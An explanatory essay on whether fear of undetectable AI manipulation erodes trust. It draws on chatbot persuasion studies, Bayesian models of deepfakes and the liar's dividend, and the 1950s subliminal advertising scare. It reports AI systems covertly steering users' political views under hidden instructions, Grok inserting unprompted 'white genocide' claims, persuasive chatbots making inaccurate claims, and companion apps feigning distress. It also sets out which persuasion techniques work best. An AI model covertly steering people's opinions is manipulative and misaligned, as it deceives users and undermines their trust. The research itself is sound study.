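# How fear of undetectable AI manipulation can erode trust even without any manipulation

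## What the fear is and what AI persuasion can actually do

Fear of undetectable AI manipulation is the belief that AI systems, or the companies, parties and governments behind them, are secretly steering what other people think and do. Even if nobody is being steered, this belief can do damage, because it gives people a standing reason to doubt genuine recordings, honest officials and sound vote counts. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, warned that democratic institutions could grow more brittle if people come to think that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, "even if this is not or barely happening". This was conjecture in an opinion piece, but the worry behind it is common. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of respondents worried about fakes made with AI, and a survey of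 AI researchers in which 79 percent were seriously concerned about the manipulation of public opinion.

### Terms

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, as when a companion app feigns distress to keep a lonely user talking. An honest advertisement with a party's name on it is open persuasion. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) emphasize awareness. They describe manipulation as pursuing a goal by influencing someone who does not fully notice or understand the influence.

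Influence is covert when the people it targets don't know its source or don't know it is happening. A chatbot exerts covert influence if its owner has secretly instructed it to favour one tax policy, even if all its arguments are sound. A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. One example, mentioned in Farid's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, is a set of automated phone calls in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote.

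Whether people trust something is separate from whether it is trustworthy. An election office that counts every ballot correctly is trustworthy even if half its county distrusts it. So a fall in trust is harmful only where the trust was deserved.

A warning about fakes can increase discernment, which is the ability to tell true items from false ones, or general scepticism, which is lower belief in all items. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a reader believes eight of every ten true headlines and four of every ten false ones before a warning, and six and two after it. The reader has become more sceptical but no more discerning, because the gap is still four. People may already lean towards scepticism. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to doubt true news too much.

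### Found, unseen, or only believed in

People sometimes discover real manipulation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) treats the episode as a blatant case of something a company could do much less noticeably.

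People are sometimes manipulated without noticing. Nobody can identify a live case while it remains undetected, but researchers can create one in an experiment. In one that Bengio and colleagues list, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 percent of them noticed the slant.

And sometimes people believe in manipulation that never took place. During the 2024 US presidential campaign a claim spread that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken photographs of their own. (A politician who calls true evidence fake can profit from such doubts, a gain that researchers call the liar's dividend.)

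The crowd had witnesses, but someone who suspects chatbots of nudging their neighbours has none, and can't tell unseen manipulation from imagined manipulation. Whether covert influence has worked or there was no influence at all, people hold opinions that feel like their own and have no message to complain about. A determined believer can therefore take an investigation that finds nothing as proof that the manipulation was well concealed.

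One can tell the two apart by examining the system instead of the person. An instruction to steer users has to affect what the chatbot writes, so, as Velez and colleagues argue, outside auditors could give it the same prompts repeatedly and check whether its answers change. But the results would settle the question only for people who trust the auditors.

### What one conversation can do

Chatbots can change political opinions by amounts that surprised some of the researchers who measured them. Two large studies appeared together in December 2025.

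*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around three national elections. In the American one, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), explained what mattered to them, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, and rated their preference again. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later.

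The influence in the American study was partly covert. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but they described it as neutral and disclosed its instructions to persuade only afterwards.

The other study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and its academic partners. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The strongest standard model moved opinion by about 12 percentage points compared with a control group. They estimate that a configuration combining every technique that had helped would move opinion by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Among participants they surveyed again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the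 immediate effect remained.

How the models persuaded people matters as much as the size of the effect, because the popular fear is of psychological trickery. The best of eight strategies was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Reframing the issue in the listener's moral terms did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian study, the chatbot for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by about 7 points when it could use facts, and by about 2.5 when its instructions ruled them out.

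So the models were mostly not bypassing anyone's reasoning. Whether they were deceiving people is less clear. In the most persuasive configurations, 30 percent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average, and participants had little chance to find out which ones during a nine-minute chat. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate and no more convincing.

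Results from 2026 are higher than the earlier laboratory numbers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the chatbots and about 6 for an advertisement in an earlier, similar study.

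AI persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. The conditions that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so much of the effect came from prompting supporters to act rather than changing people's views.

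### What happens outside the paid survey

In all of these experiments, people were paid to sit through a political argument. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when the argument comes up during ordinary chatbot use. They built a working chatbot service, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for eight weeks. Some used an unmodified chatbot. Others used one with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A further group used the unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

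Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one policy question, those effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 percent never saw the message. The other part is that a passing mention, typically about 54 words in a conversation about something else, does little to persuade. Among people the chatbot did reach, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave it the most openings were no more persuaded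 than the rest.

The stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and its members were less willing to keep using it. The difference in perceived persuasive intent was 0.128 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen steered user would be more suspicious than a randomly chosen unsteered user about 54 percent of the time. So although users detected the manipulation as a group, an individual user's suspicion was almost worthless as evidence of it.

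The experiment may overstate the effect of AI persuasion in some ways and understate it in others. Few Americans have fixed views on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. A company willing to push harder would probably have a larger effect, at a greater risk of exposure.

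Bengio and colleagues collect laboratory results in which AI text or conversation shifts beliefs by 9 to 21 points, often about as much as human persuaders do. They describe real-world use as documented but "not yet widespread". Criminals and political operators do use AI to influence people, but when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that the public had shared the material. Only around 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The report gives several reasons for the gap between laboratory and real-world effects. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, mistakes have consequences outside the laboratory, and rival messages compete. The report also lists reasons the gap might close, including growing emotional attachment to chatbots and training methods that reward a model for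 pleasing its users.

### The dispute over elections

Those who expect large effects point first to the size of the laboratory results. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point and conclude that the effects of AI persuasion are on a different scale. Chen and colleagues add that as people come to rely on AI for political information, whoever gains control of a popular system could quickly run a persuasion campaign through it on many people at once. The persuader would not need a leading company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most convincing replies.

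Simon and Altay think such forecasts overestimate persuasion and underestimate the other influences on voters. Party loyalty and social identity shape most votes long before a campaign begins, and people have limited attention and many competing sources of information. In one experiment, an eight-month campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each and had minimal impact. Before the 2024 American election, Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect it, but he did not say how much. Simon and Altay later reviewed that year's elections and found that the large effects others had predicted did not occur, and that politicians' own lies mattered far more.

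Advertisements are not conversations, so evidence about advertising cannot settle how persuasive AI can be. But in the survey by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary campaign video moved opinion by 13.5 points, while advertising in real campaigns moves votes by less than one. The first figure measures a policy opinion minutes later and the second a vote weeks later, but a gap that wide suggests that the survey setting inflates every kind of persuasion. Compared with the advertisements, the chatbots were about one and a half times as strong on one issue and a little over twice as strong on the other, which is an advantage any campaign would want but far from mind control.

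The two camps mostly agree about the effects of a persuasive conversation but differ over how many voters will have one. As a rough calculation, suppose a conversation moves a voter's chance of backing a candidate by 10 points and a third of that lasts until polling day. If 5 percent of the electorate has such a conversation, all pushed the same way, the result shifts by about 0.17 points. A shift of one point would take 30 percent of the electorate. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, not people, and they may well grow.

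The fear therefore has some basis. Chatbot owners can alter what their systems tell millions of people, a hidden instruction can shift opinion slightly, and even a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close race. But the belief that unseen AI steering is already changing votes on a large scale goes well beyond this evidence. Covert persuasion had only a weak effect in its one long field test, and researchers have not found AI steering changing votes on that scale in any election.

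## A model of how suspicion weakens true evidence

Someone who overestimates how common AI fakes are can reason correctly from that estimate and still reject a genuine recording. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much harm the overestimate can do.

### What a video is worth

Suppose someone has accused a minister of taking a bribe, and a video of the handover then appears online. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

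posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the viewer's odds that the minister took the bribe before the video appeared, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. For a video, the likelihood ratio is:

P(video appears if the event happened) ÷ P(convincing fake appears if it did not)

The top of the fraction depends on how often people film such events and release the footage. The bottom is the rate of fakes.

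Suppose the viewer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a bribe took place, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a real bribe has a 0.5 chance of yielding a video. If the chance of a fake video when there was no bribe is 0.005, a video is 100 times as likely with a bribe as without one. Seeing the video then raises the odds to 25 to 1, or 96 percent. A higher rate of fakes would make the same video much weaker evidence.

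| Assumed rate of fakes | Likelihood ratio | Belief if a video appears | Belief if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 96% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 71% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 33% | 14% |

At the lowest rate, the viewer's opinion of the minister depends almost entirely on whether a video turns up. At the highest rate, a video still affects that opinion, but much less.

Viewers don't know the true rate, so they go by the perceived rate of fakes, which is how often they think convincing fakes occur. Take 1,000 accusations like this one, 200 of them true, in a world where the true rate is 0.005. Genuine videos emerge in 100 cases and fakes in 4. A viewer who assumes a rate of 0.25 gives each video a one-in-three chance of being genuine. If she accepts only what is more likely than not, she rejects them all, and so throws away 100 true recordings to avoid 4 false ones. In those 100 cases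 nobody faked anything. (If the true rate were 0.25, there would be 200 fakes, and her caution would be sensible.)

Suspicion also pushes people back towards what they already thought. Suppose the minister's supporters initially put the probability of guilt at 5 percent and opponents put it at 60. If everyone assumes a low rate of fakes, the video raises those figures to 84 and 99 percent, so both groups now think the minister is guilty. If everyone assumes a rate of 0.25, the figures rise only to about 10 and 75 percent. Partisans can therefore disagree about a recording even if everyone is reasoning in good faith.

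*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) compares three things the rate of fakes could measure: the number of fakes that exist, people's ability to make them, and the propensity of relevant, convincing fakes to turn up. Harris favours propensity because it takes motive into account. A society of saints would have little to fear from deepfake software, and a video of a politician using a slur deserves more doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to fake. Harris also mentions a subjective version, in which believing that others can make convincing fakes is enough to stop a person gaining knowledge from a genuine video. He doesn't settle whether that version is right. In the Bayesian model, however, the calculation uses only the viewer's own estimate of the rate, and the true rate determines how wrong the result is.

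### When a search finds nothing

The same rule applies to fears of covert steering. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a chatbot is manipulating its users. Auditors then run a search that would catch such manipulation 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing. A clean chatbot would always pass this search, and a manipulative one would pass 40 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and suspicion falls to about 15 percent. A second clean search, using an independent and equally sensitive method, would lower it to about 6 percent.

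If the search could never catch this kind of manipulation, clean and manipulative chatbots would both pass every time, so the ratio would be 1 and suspicion would stay at 30 percent. Reassurance doesn't work on people who define the manipulation as undetectable because they have already assumed that no audit, leak inquiry or official denial can change their suspicion.

Some people who believe an AI is manipulative go further and treat a clean result as evidence of skilful concealment. That inference is valid only if manipulative systems pass the search more often than clean ones. This is impossible if the search has no false alarms, because clean systems then always pass.

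The suspicion may still be true. Its probability was 30 percent before the search and is still 30 percent after it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, steered users had almost no way to tell that the chatbot was steering them. But a lack of evidence doesn't support the belief in undetectable manipulation. That belief has to rest on other grounds, such as who has the motive and the access, and what they have done before.

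Whether manipulation can be detected also depends on who is looking. Steering that no single user notices may still show up in an audit. Larger effects are harder to hide. A secret campaign that moved millions of votes would probably leave some trace in polls and results, even if nobody ever found the messages.

Game theorists make a similar distinction. In the usual "cheap talk" game, lying carries no penalty and the listener cannot detect it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds a detector that gives the listener imperfect evidence of a lie. This puts the listener in the same position as the person whose auditors catch 60 percent.

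Real detectors raise false alarms too. In an example from *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), 1 percent of items are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the genuine items. Only about 48 percent of the flagged items are synthetic. By the same arithmetic, an item that passes has only a 0.1 percent chance of being synthetic, but only if the fakes resemble those used to calibrate the detector. The catch rate for a new kind of fake may be close to zero, in which case a pass is very little evidence that an item is genuine.

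### The argument for a general collapse

So far the damage is limited to one viewer and one piece of evidence. Some philosophers fear that it could spread until recordings, and then people's word, lose most of their value. Their argument is easiest to assess as a series of steps:

1. Recordings are strong evidence because they are hard to fake. People trust video partly because faking it used to take so much time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains.
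2. Cheap deepfakes weaken that evidence. The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that they reduce the information videos carry. He compares them to harmless king snakes that look like venomous coral snakes. The more mimics there are, the less a snake's colours reveal about whether it is dangerous.
3. Recordings keep people honest. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, points out that they correct false statements, as the White House tapes did when Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up. More importantly, she thinks, people speak more carefully about public events when they know a camera may have been running.
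4. Public disputes over alleged fakes will teach people to distrust recordings in general. Rini calls these disputes "backstop crises". Her main worry is reflexive distrust of every recording, more than belief in fakes.
5. Once recordings lose their authority, speakers have less reason to be truthful. Testimony gets worse, and people are then right to distrust it.

Bayes' rule supports Fallis's claim about information, but the size of the loss depends on the starting rate. If the rate rises tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001, belief in the bribery example falls only from 99.9 to 99.2 percent. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a direct reply to Fallis, accepts that deepfakes produce more false positives but says the threat may still be negligible. The steps of the argument about public behaviour are less certain. Rini describes her own claims about backstop crises as speculative.

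The last step turns a loss of trust into a spiral, and the best-known model of one comes from economics. In 1970 George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their own cars but buyers know only the average. In a version of his example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000 for it. The same thing happens at any other price, so nobody sells a car.

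With recordings, belief plays the role of price. A clerk who secretly films a bribe takes a risk in the hope that people will believe the footage. If they won't, fewer clerks will bother, while forgers, who can make fakes with little effort, carry on. In the bribery example with a fake rate of 0.05, suppose the chance that a real bribe yields a video drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Belief falls from 71 to 33 percent, as it would if fakes had become five times as common. Viewers who notice the change become even more suspicious. The spiral depends on honest people giving up recording for this reason, which is a guess.

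Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names help buyers tell good used cars from bad ones. The nearest equivalent for media is a provenance record, data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it has been changed. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that such records can raise confidence in verified material even if most of the internet stays unlabelled. Warin (2025), in *Mis-, Dis-, and Malinformation*, reaches a compatible conclusion from a game-theoretic model and recommends making it easier to establish the truth.

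### Modelling a false denial

As provenance signatures become normal, a bystander's unsigned phone video becomes easier to dismiss. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) present a formal model of the liar's dividend, which they define as one minus the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine. Suppose that 30 percent of recordings are fakes, none of them signed, and that 90 percent of the genuine ones are signed. Every 100 recordings then include 30 fakes and 7 unsigned genuine ones, so an unsigned recording has only a 19 percent chance of being genuine. Without any signatures, the chance would be 70 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that even a strong detector raises the chance for an unsigned recording to only 69 percent, leaving a dividend of 31 percent.

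The denial itself carries very little information, because innocent and guilty ministers alike deny taking bribes. It works mainly by raising the viewer's estimate of the rate of fakes. If the minister's talk of deepfakes moves that estimate from 0.005 to 0.05, belief in the bribe drops from 96 to 71 percent. (The experiments in *Liar's Dividend* found that false denials pay off mainly against scandals reported in text, and much less clearly against video.)

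Corroboration used to be a good answer to a denial. Rini recalls that in 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. Even at a fake rate of 0.05, two independent videos have a combined ratio of 100 and restore belief to 96 percent. But if one forger could have generated both in an evening, the second adds almost no evidence. Rini considers the ability to produce fakes on demand one of the main differences between deepfakes and older trickery.

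More evidence may not settle the disagreement. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models listeners who are unsure of both the facts and the speaker's motives. A bad speaker sends the messages that a good speaker would send if the facts were different, much as a guilty minister calls a genuine tape a forgery because an innocent minister would say that of a forged one. The listeners still disagree even after infinitely many messages.

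### Trust in practices rather than pictures

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks the collapse argument relies on the wrong account of why recordings deserve belief. On Rini's account, watching a video has been more like seeing an event than hearing about it, and deepfakes would reduce video to another form of testimony. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people, through a practice of filming, editing and publishing that has norms against deception and penalties for breaking them. Deepfakes add to the violations of those norms, so recordings become somewhat less reliable but remain the same kind of evidence.

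His evidence comes from the history of photography. Photographers combined negatives from the 1840s onwards. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits", the *New York World* asked who could from then on "trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, with the heads of real communards on the bodies of actors. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Yet news photography became more trustworthy over the following decades, largely because journalists made honesty part of their professional identity and turned "faker" into an insult.

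Rini anticipated part of this objection. She suggests that trust survived altered photographs partly because people could check a doubtful photograph against video, but they have nothing comparable to check video against. She also expects deepfakes to be more gripping than still pictures and much easier to mass-produce. Habgood-Coote suggests that no single kind of evidence may be needed to verify the rest, since people can check different sources against one another.

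The history shows that trust can recover from widespread fakery, though the recovery took decades. It also suggests that the simple model should let the rate of fakes vary with where a video appears. A viewer who assumes a rate of 0.25 for anonymous accounts can, without contradiction, assume 0.005 for a broadcaster that fires people for faking, and the same footage shown there still raises the viewer's belief to 96 percent. Harris makes a similar point about trusted channels, and adds that people who stick to them miss true information from elsewhere.

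This protection does little for a witness with a phone and no reputation. It also fails when people suspect the channel itself, such as when someone believes that AI companies or governments are secretly steering broadcasters and election offices. That person has no source left that they believe is rarely manipulated, so fear of hidden steering may do more damage than fear of fake videos alone.

### What happens when people judge real and fake speeches

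Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, ran five experiments that test parts of this model. In one, which varied the proportion of fakes, they showed 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as text, sound, silent video or full video, and asked whether each was fabricated. Some participants saw 4 fakes and others saw 16. They told nobody the proportion and gave no feedback until the end.

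The share of fakes made little difference to how well participants told real speeches from fake ones. Those who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fake ones, so they were less likely to call a given speech fake. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high rate of fakes and so hesitate to give that many "fake" answers.

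The Bayesian model predicts that people become more suspicious when they perceive a higher rate of fakes, but the experiment varied the actual rate. Participants had no direct way to learn which group they were in, and their accuracy didn't change as they saw more speeches, so the result isn't clear evidence against the model. It suggests that a real surge in fakes wouldn't automatically make viewers suspicious, but leaves open what happens when someone tells them that fakes are everywhere.

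The simple model ignores what viewers can judge by watching and listening. In another of the experiments, people accepted as real 86 percent of real presidential videos and 28 percent of deepfakes with computer-generated voices, so a viewer's impression that a video was real had a likelihood ratio of about 3. That is useful, but far weaker than the ratio of 100 that comes from a low rate of fakes. The deepfakes were also made with 2023 software.

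In the closest test of suspicion itself, 200 people wrote what came to mind after each clip or quotation, without being asked whether it was authentic. Some had first watched an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses transform, and the rest saw it at the end. Seeing it first raised correct suspicion of fakes by 7.4 points, a result just short of statistical significance, and false suspicion of genuine speeches by 6.3 points. The second increase is large, since people voiced suspicion of genuine items only about 5 to 9 percent of the time across the whole experiment, depending on the format. Seeing the deepfake first made people more sceptical overall but hardly any better at telling true from false.

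## The subliminal advertising scare

In the late 1950s many Americans came to fear subliminal advertising, which means showing or playing a message too briefly or faintly for people to notice, in the hope that it will influence them anyway. The method probably persuaded nobody, since careful tests never found that it could sell anything the way its inventor claimed. Any damage the scare did must therefore have come from the fear itself.

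### What Vicary claimed and what he admitted

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told a press conference in New York that he had found a way to advertise to people without their noticing. He said his company had fitted a device to the projector of a New Jersey cinema and for six weeks had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" over the films every five seconds. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in a 2007 article in Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, reported an audience of 45,699 and sales increases of 57.7 percent for popcorn and 18.1 percent for Coca-Cola.

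Later accounts garble these figures. B&T, an Australian trade magazine, swaps the two products, and *Eat Popcorn The Current State of the Priming Train Wreck* (2022) puts the increase for popcorn at 37 percent. The reports closest to the event agree that popcorn rose more. TIME printed the same two numbers as the *Journal*, and Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) gave 57.5 percent for popcorn. The size of the audience is less certain. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) mentions that the historian Charles Acland thinks it may have been a "wild estimate".

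Nobody could check Vicary's claims, because he never published the study. According to *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992), one of the most detailed accounts appeared in a magazine for schoolchildren. Vicary also seems to have compared sales during the test only with the cinema's usual sales, so a popular film or a hot week could have caused an increase without any flashed messages.

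The press was horrified all the same. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, asked why a device that worked for popcorn wouldn't work for politicians, and proposed attaching it to the next nuclear bomb due for testing. The *Christian Century* advised readers to buy only brands that carried an affidavit against subliminal projection. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. Ordinary citizens seem to have been calmer. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, told *Broadcasting Telecasting* that some had written to ask about the technique but only a few had complained. Those few feared that someone would use it to "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies, which was already a public fear in its own right.

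Vicary showed his machine to the FCC and members of Congress in Washington on 13 January 1958. Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958) describes two demonstrations of about four minutes each, in which "Eat popcorn" and then "fight polio" flashed every five seconds. Each flash lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as in the cinema, but no observer saw any of them. Vicary wanted permission to use the process on television and proposed that stations announce it before and after each programme, which he thought would make it ethical.

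One senator at the demonstration joked that he wanted a hot dog. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* quotes the trade paper *Printer's Ink*, which observed that the officials had gone to see something invisible, had not seen it, and "seemed satisfied". They would have seen nothing whether the technique was powerful or useless, so only a test of what people did afterwards could have shown whether it worked.

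In 1962, after his company had closed, Vicary gave an interview to *Advertising Age*. He said the company had done no research beyond what it needed for a patent application, that he had "a small amount of data-too small to be meaningful", and that he and his colleagues shouldn't have used it for promotion. Many later writers report a fuller confession. Vokey (2013), in *Subliminal Messages*, writes that Vicary admitted to making the whole thing up, and Scientific American's *A Short History of the Rise, Fall and Rise of Subliminal Messaging* reports that he admitted faking the study. Pratkanis also writes that Vicary called it a fabrication, but in the words he quotes from the interview, Vicary admits only that he had no meaningful evidence. Vicary may still have invented the results, but something probably did run in the cinema, because according to B&T, its manager told *Motion Picture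 Daily* that the experiment had made no difference.

### Tests of the hidden messages

Several people tried to reproduce the effect at the height of the scare. According to Pratkanis, Henry Link, the president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to a controlled test supervised by an independent research firm, and sales of popcorn and Coke didn't change. A television station in Bangor, Maine, inserted "WRITE W-TWO" into one frame in every 250 during half of its film programmes to see whether more letters arrived. After two months, the station's president said only "We can't yet tell if it does anything", according to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*. Television Digest's *Subliminal Gimmicks* (1958) reported that about 300 broadcasters and advertising people in San Francisco sat through half an hour of hidden Coca-Cola messages, and none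 of them named Coca-Cola.

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran the best-known test in 1958. During *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night programme, it flashed a message on screen 352 times, telling viewers to telephone. (Sources differ on whether the wording was "Phone Now", "Call Now" or "telephone now".) Telephone use didn't rise, and nobody called the station. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, it received close to 500 letters by Pratkanis's account, or thousands according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* Pratkanis reports that none of the letters had the right answer, but almost half of the writers said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme.

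The viewers who reported hunger had apparently heard about the popcorn. The test had no comparison group, and many people want a snack on a Sunday night whatever is on television, so the broadcast may not have changed how anyone felt. The instruction to telephone is also unlikely to have made anyone hungry. Viewers who knew that someone was trying to influence them seem to have taken an ordinary appetite as a sign of that influence.

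Researchers later used self-help tapes to test that explanation properly. By the late 1980s Americans were buying cassettes of music or ocean waves that supposedly contained inaudible encouragement. Pratkanis and two colleagues recruited volunteers who were keen to try them, measured their memory and self-esteem, and gave each a tape with a label that promised to improve one or the other. Half of the labels were wrong. The volunteers listened every day for five weeks, and then the researchers measured their memory and self-esteem again.

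The researchers varied the tapes' labels and contents separately, so they could distinguish the effect of the messages from the effect of believing in them. If the messages worked, people with memory messages would improve at memory tests regardless of the label, while any improvement caused by expectation would match the label. The tapes affected none of 14 measures, according to Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says*, yet volunteers with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those with "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had improved. Pratkanis found that these beliefs followed the label even when it was wrong.

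*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) reported three such experiments with a total of 237 people. The experiments were double-blind, so neither the listeners nor the staff who dealt with them knew which messages a tape was supposed to contain. After a month of use, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Everyone improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem, which Greenwald and colleagues attributed to a general placebo effect, though practice at the tests might also explain some of the improvement. More than a third of the listeners had the illusion of improving in the area named on their tape's label.

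Some tapes may have contained no messages. Brannon and Brock's *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy* describes a 1988 study in which sound engineers analysed commercial tapes and found no sign of speech. It also describes an experiment on rock songs that allegedly contained satanic messages, audible when the songs were played backwards. Listeners heard such messages only if someone had told them what to listen for.

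The tape experiments are only indirect evidence about fear, because their volunteers hoped to be influenced, while the public of 1957 dreaded it. But the experiments show that a person's sense of having been influenced can come entirely from what someone told them. If that is also true of chatbots, surveys asking people whether an AI has manipulated them will partly measure what they have read in the news.

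### Small effects in the laboratory

Psychologists have since found that stimuli people don't notice can affect them slightly. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. At the subjective threshold, people say they are guessing whether they saw something. At the objective threshold, which is lower, their guesses are no better than chance. Between the two, people pick up some information without knowing it. In an 1898 experiment, people stood so far from cards that each character looked like a blur, but they still guessed the characters correctly more often than chance would predict. Below the objective threshold there is no good evidence of any effect, and Vokey puts Vicary's flashes well below it.

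One reliable laboratory effect depends on precise timing. *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (University of Washington, 1996) describes research in which Anthony Greenwald, who also led the tape study, flashed a hidden word just before a visible one that people had to identify quickly. They made many more mistakes when the two words disagreed in meaning. But the effect appeared only if the second word followed within about a tenth of a second, which is far too little time for a moviegoer to go and buy popcorn.

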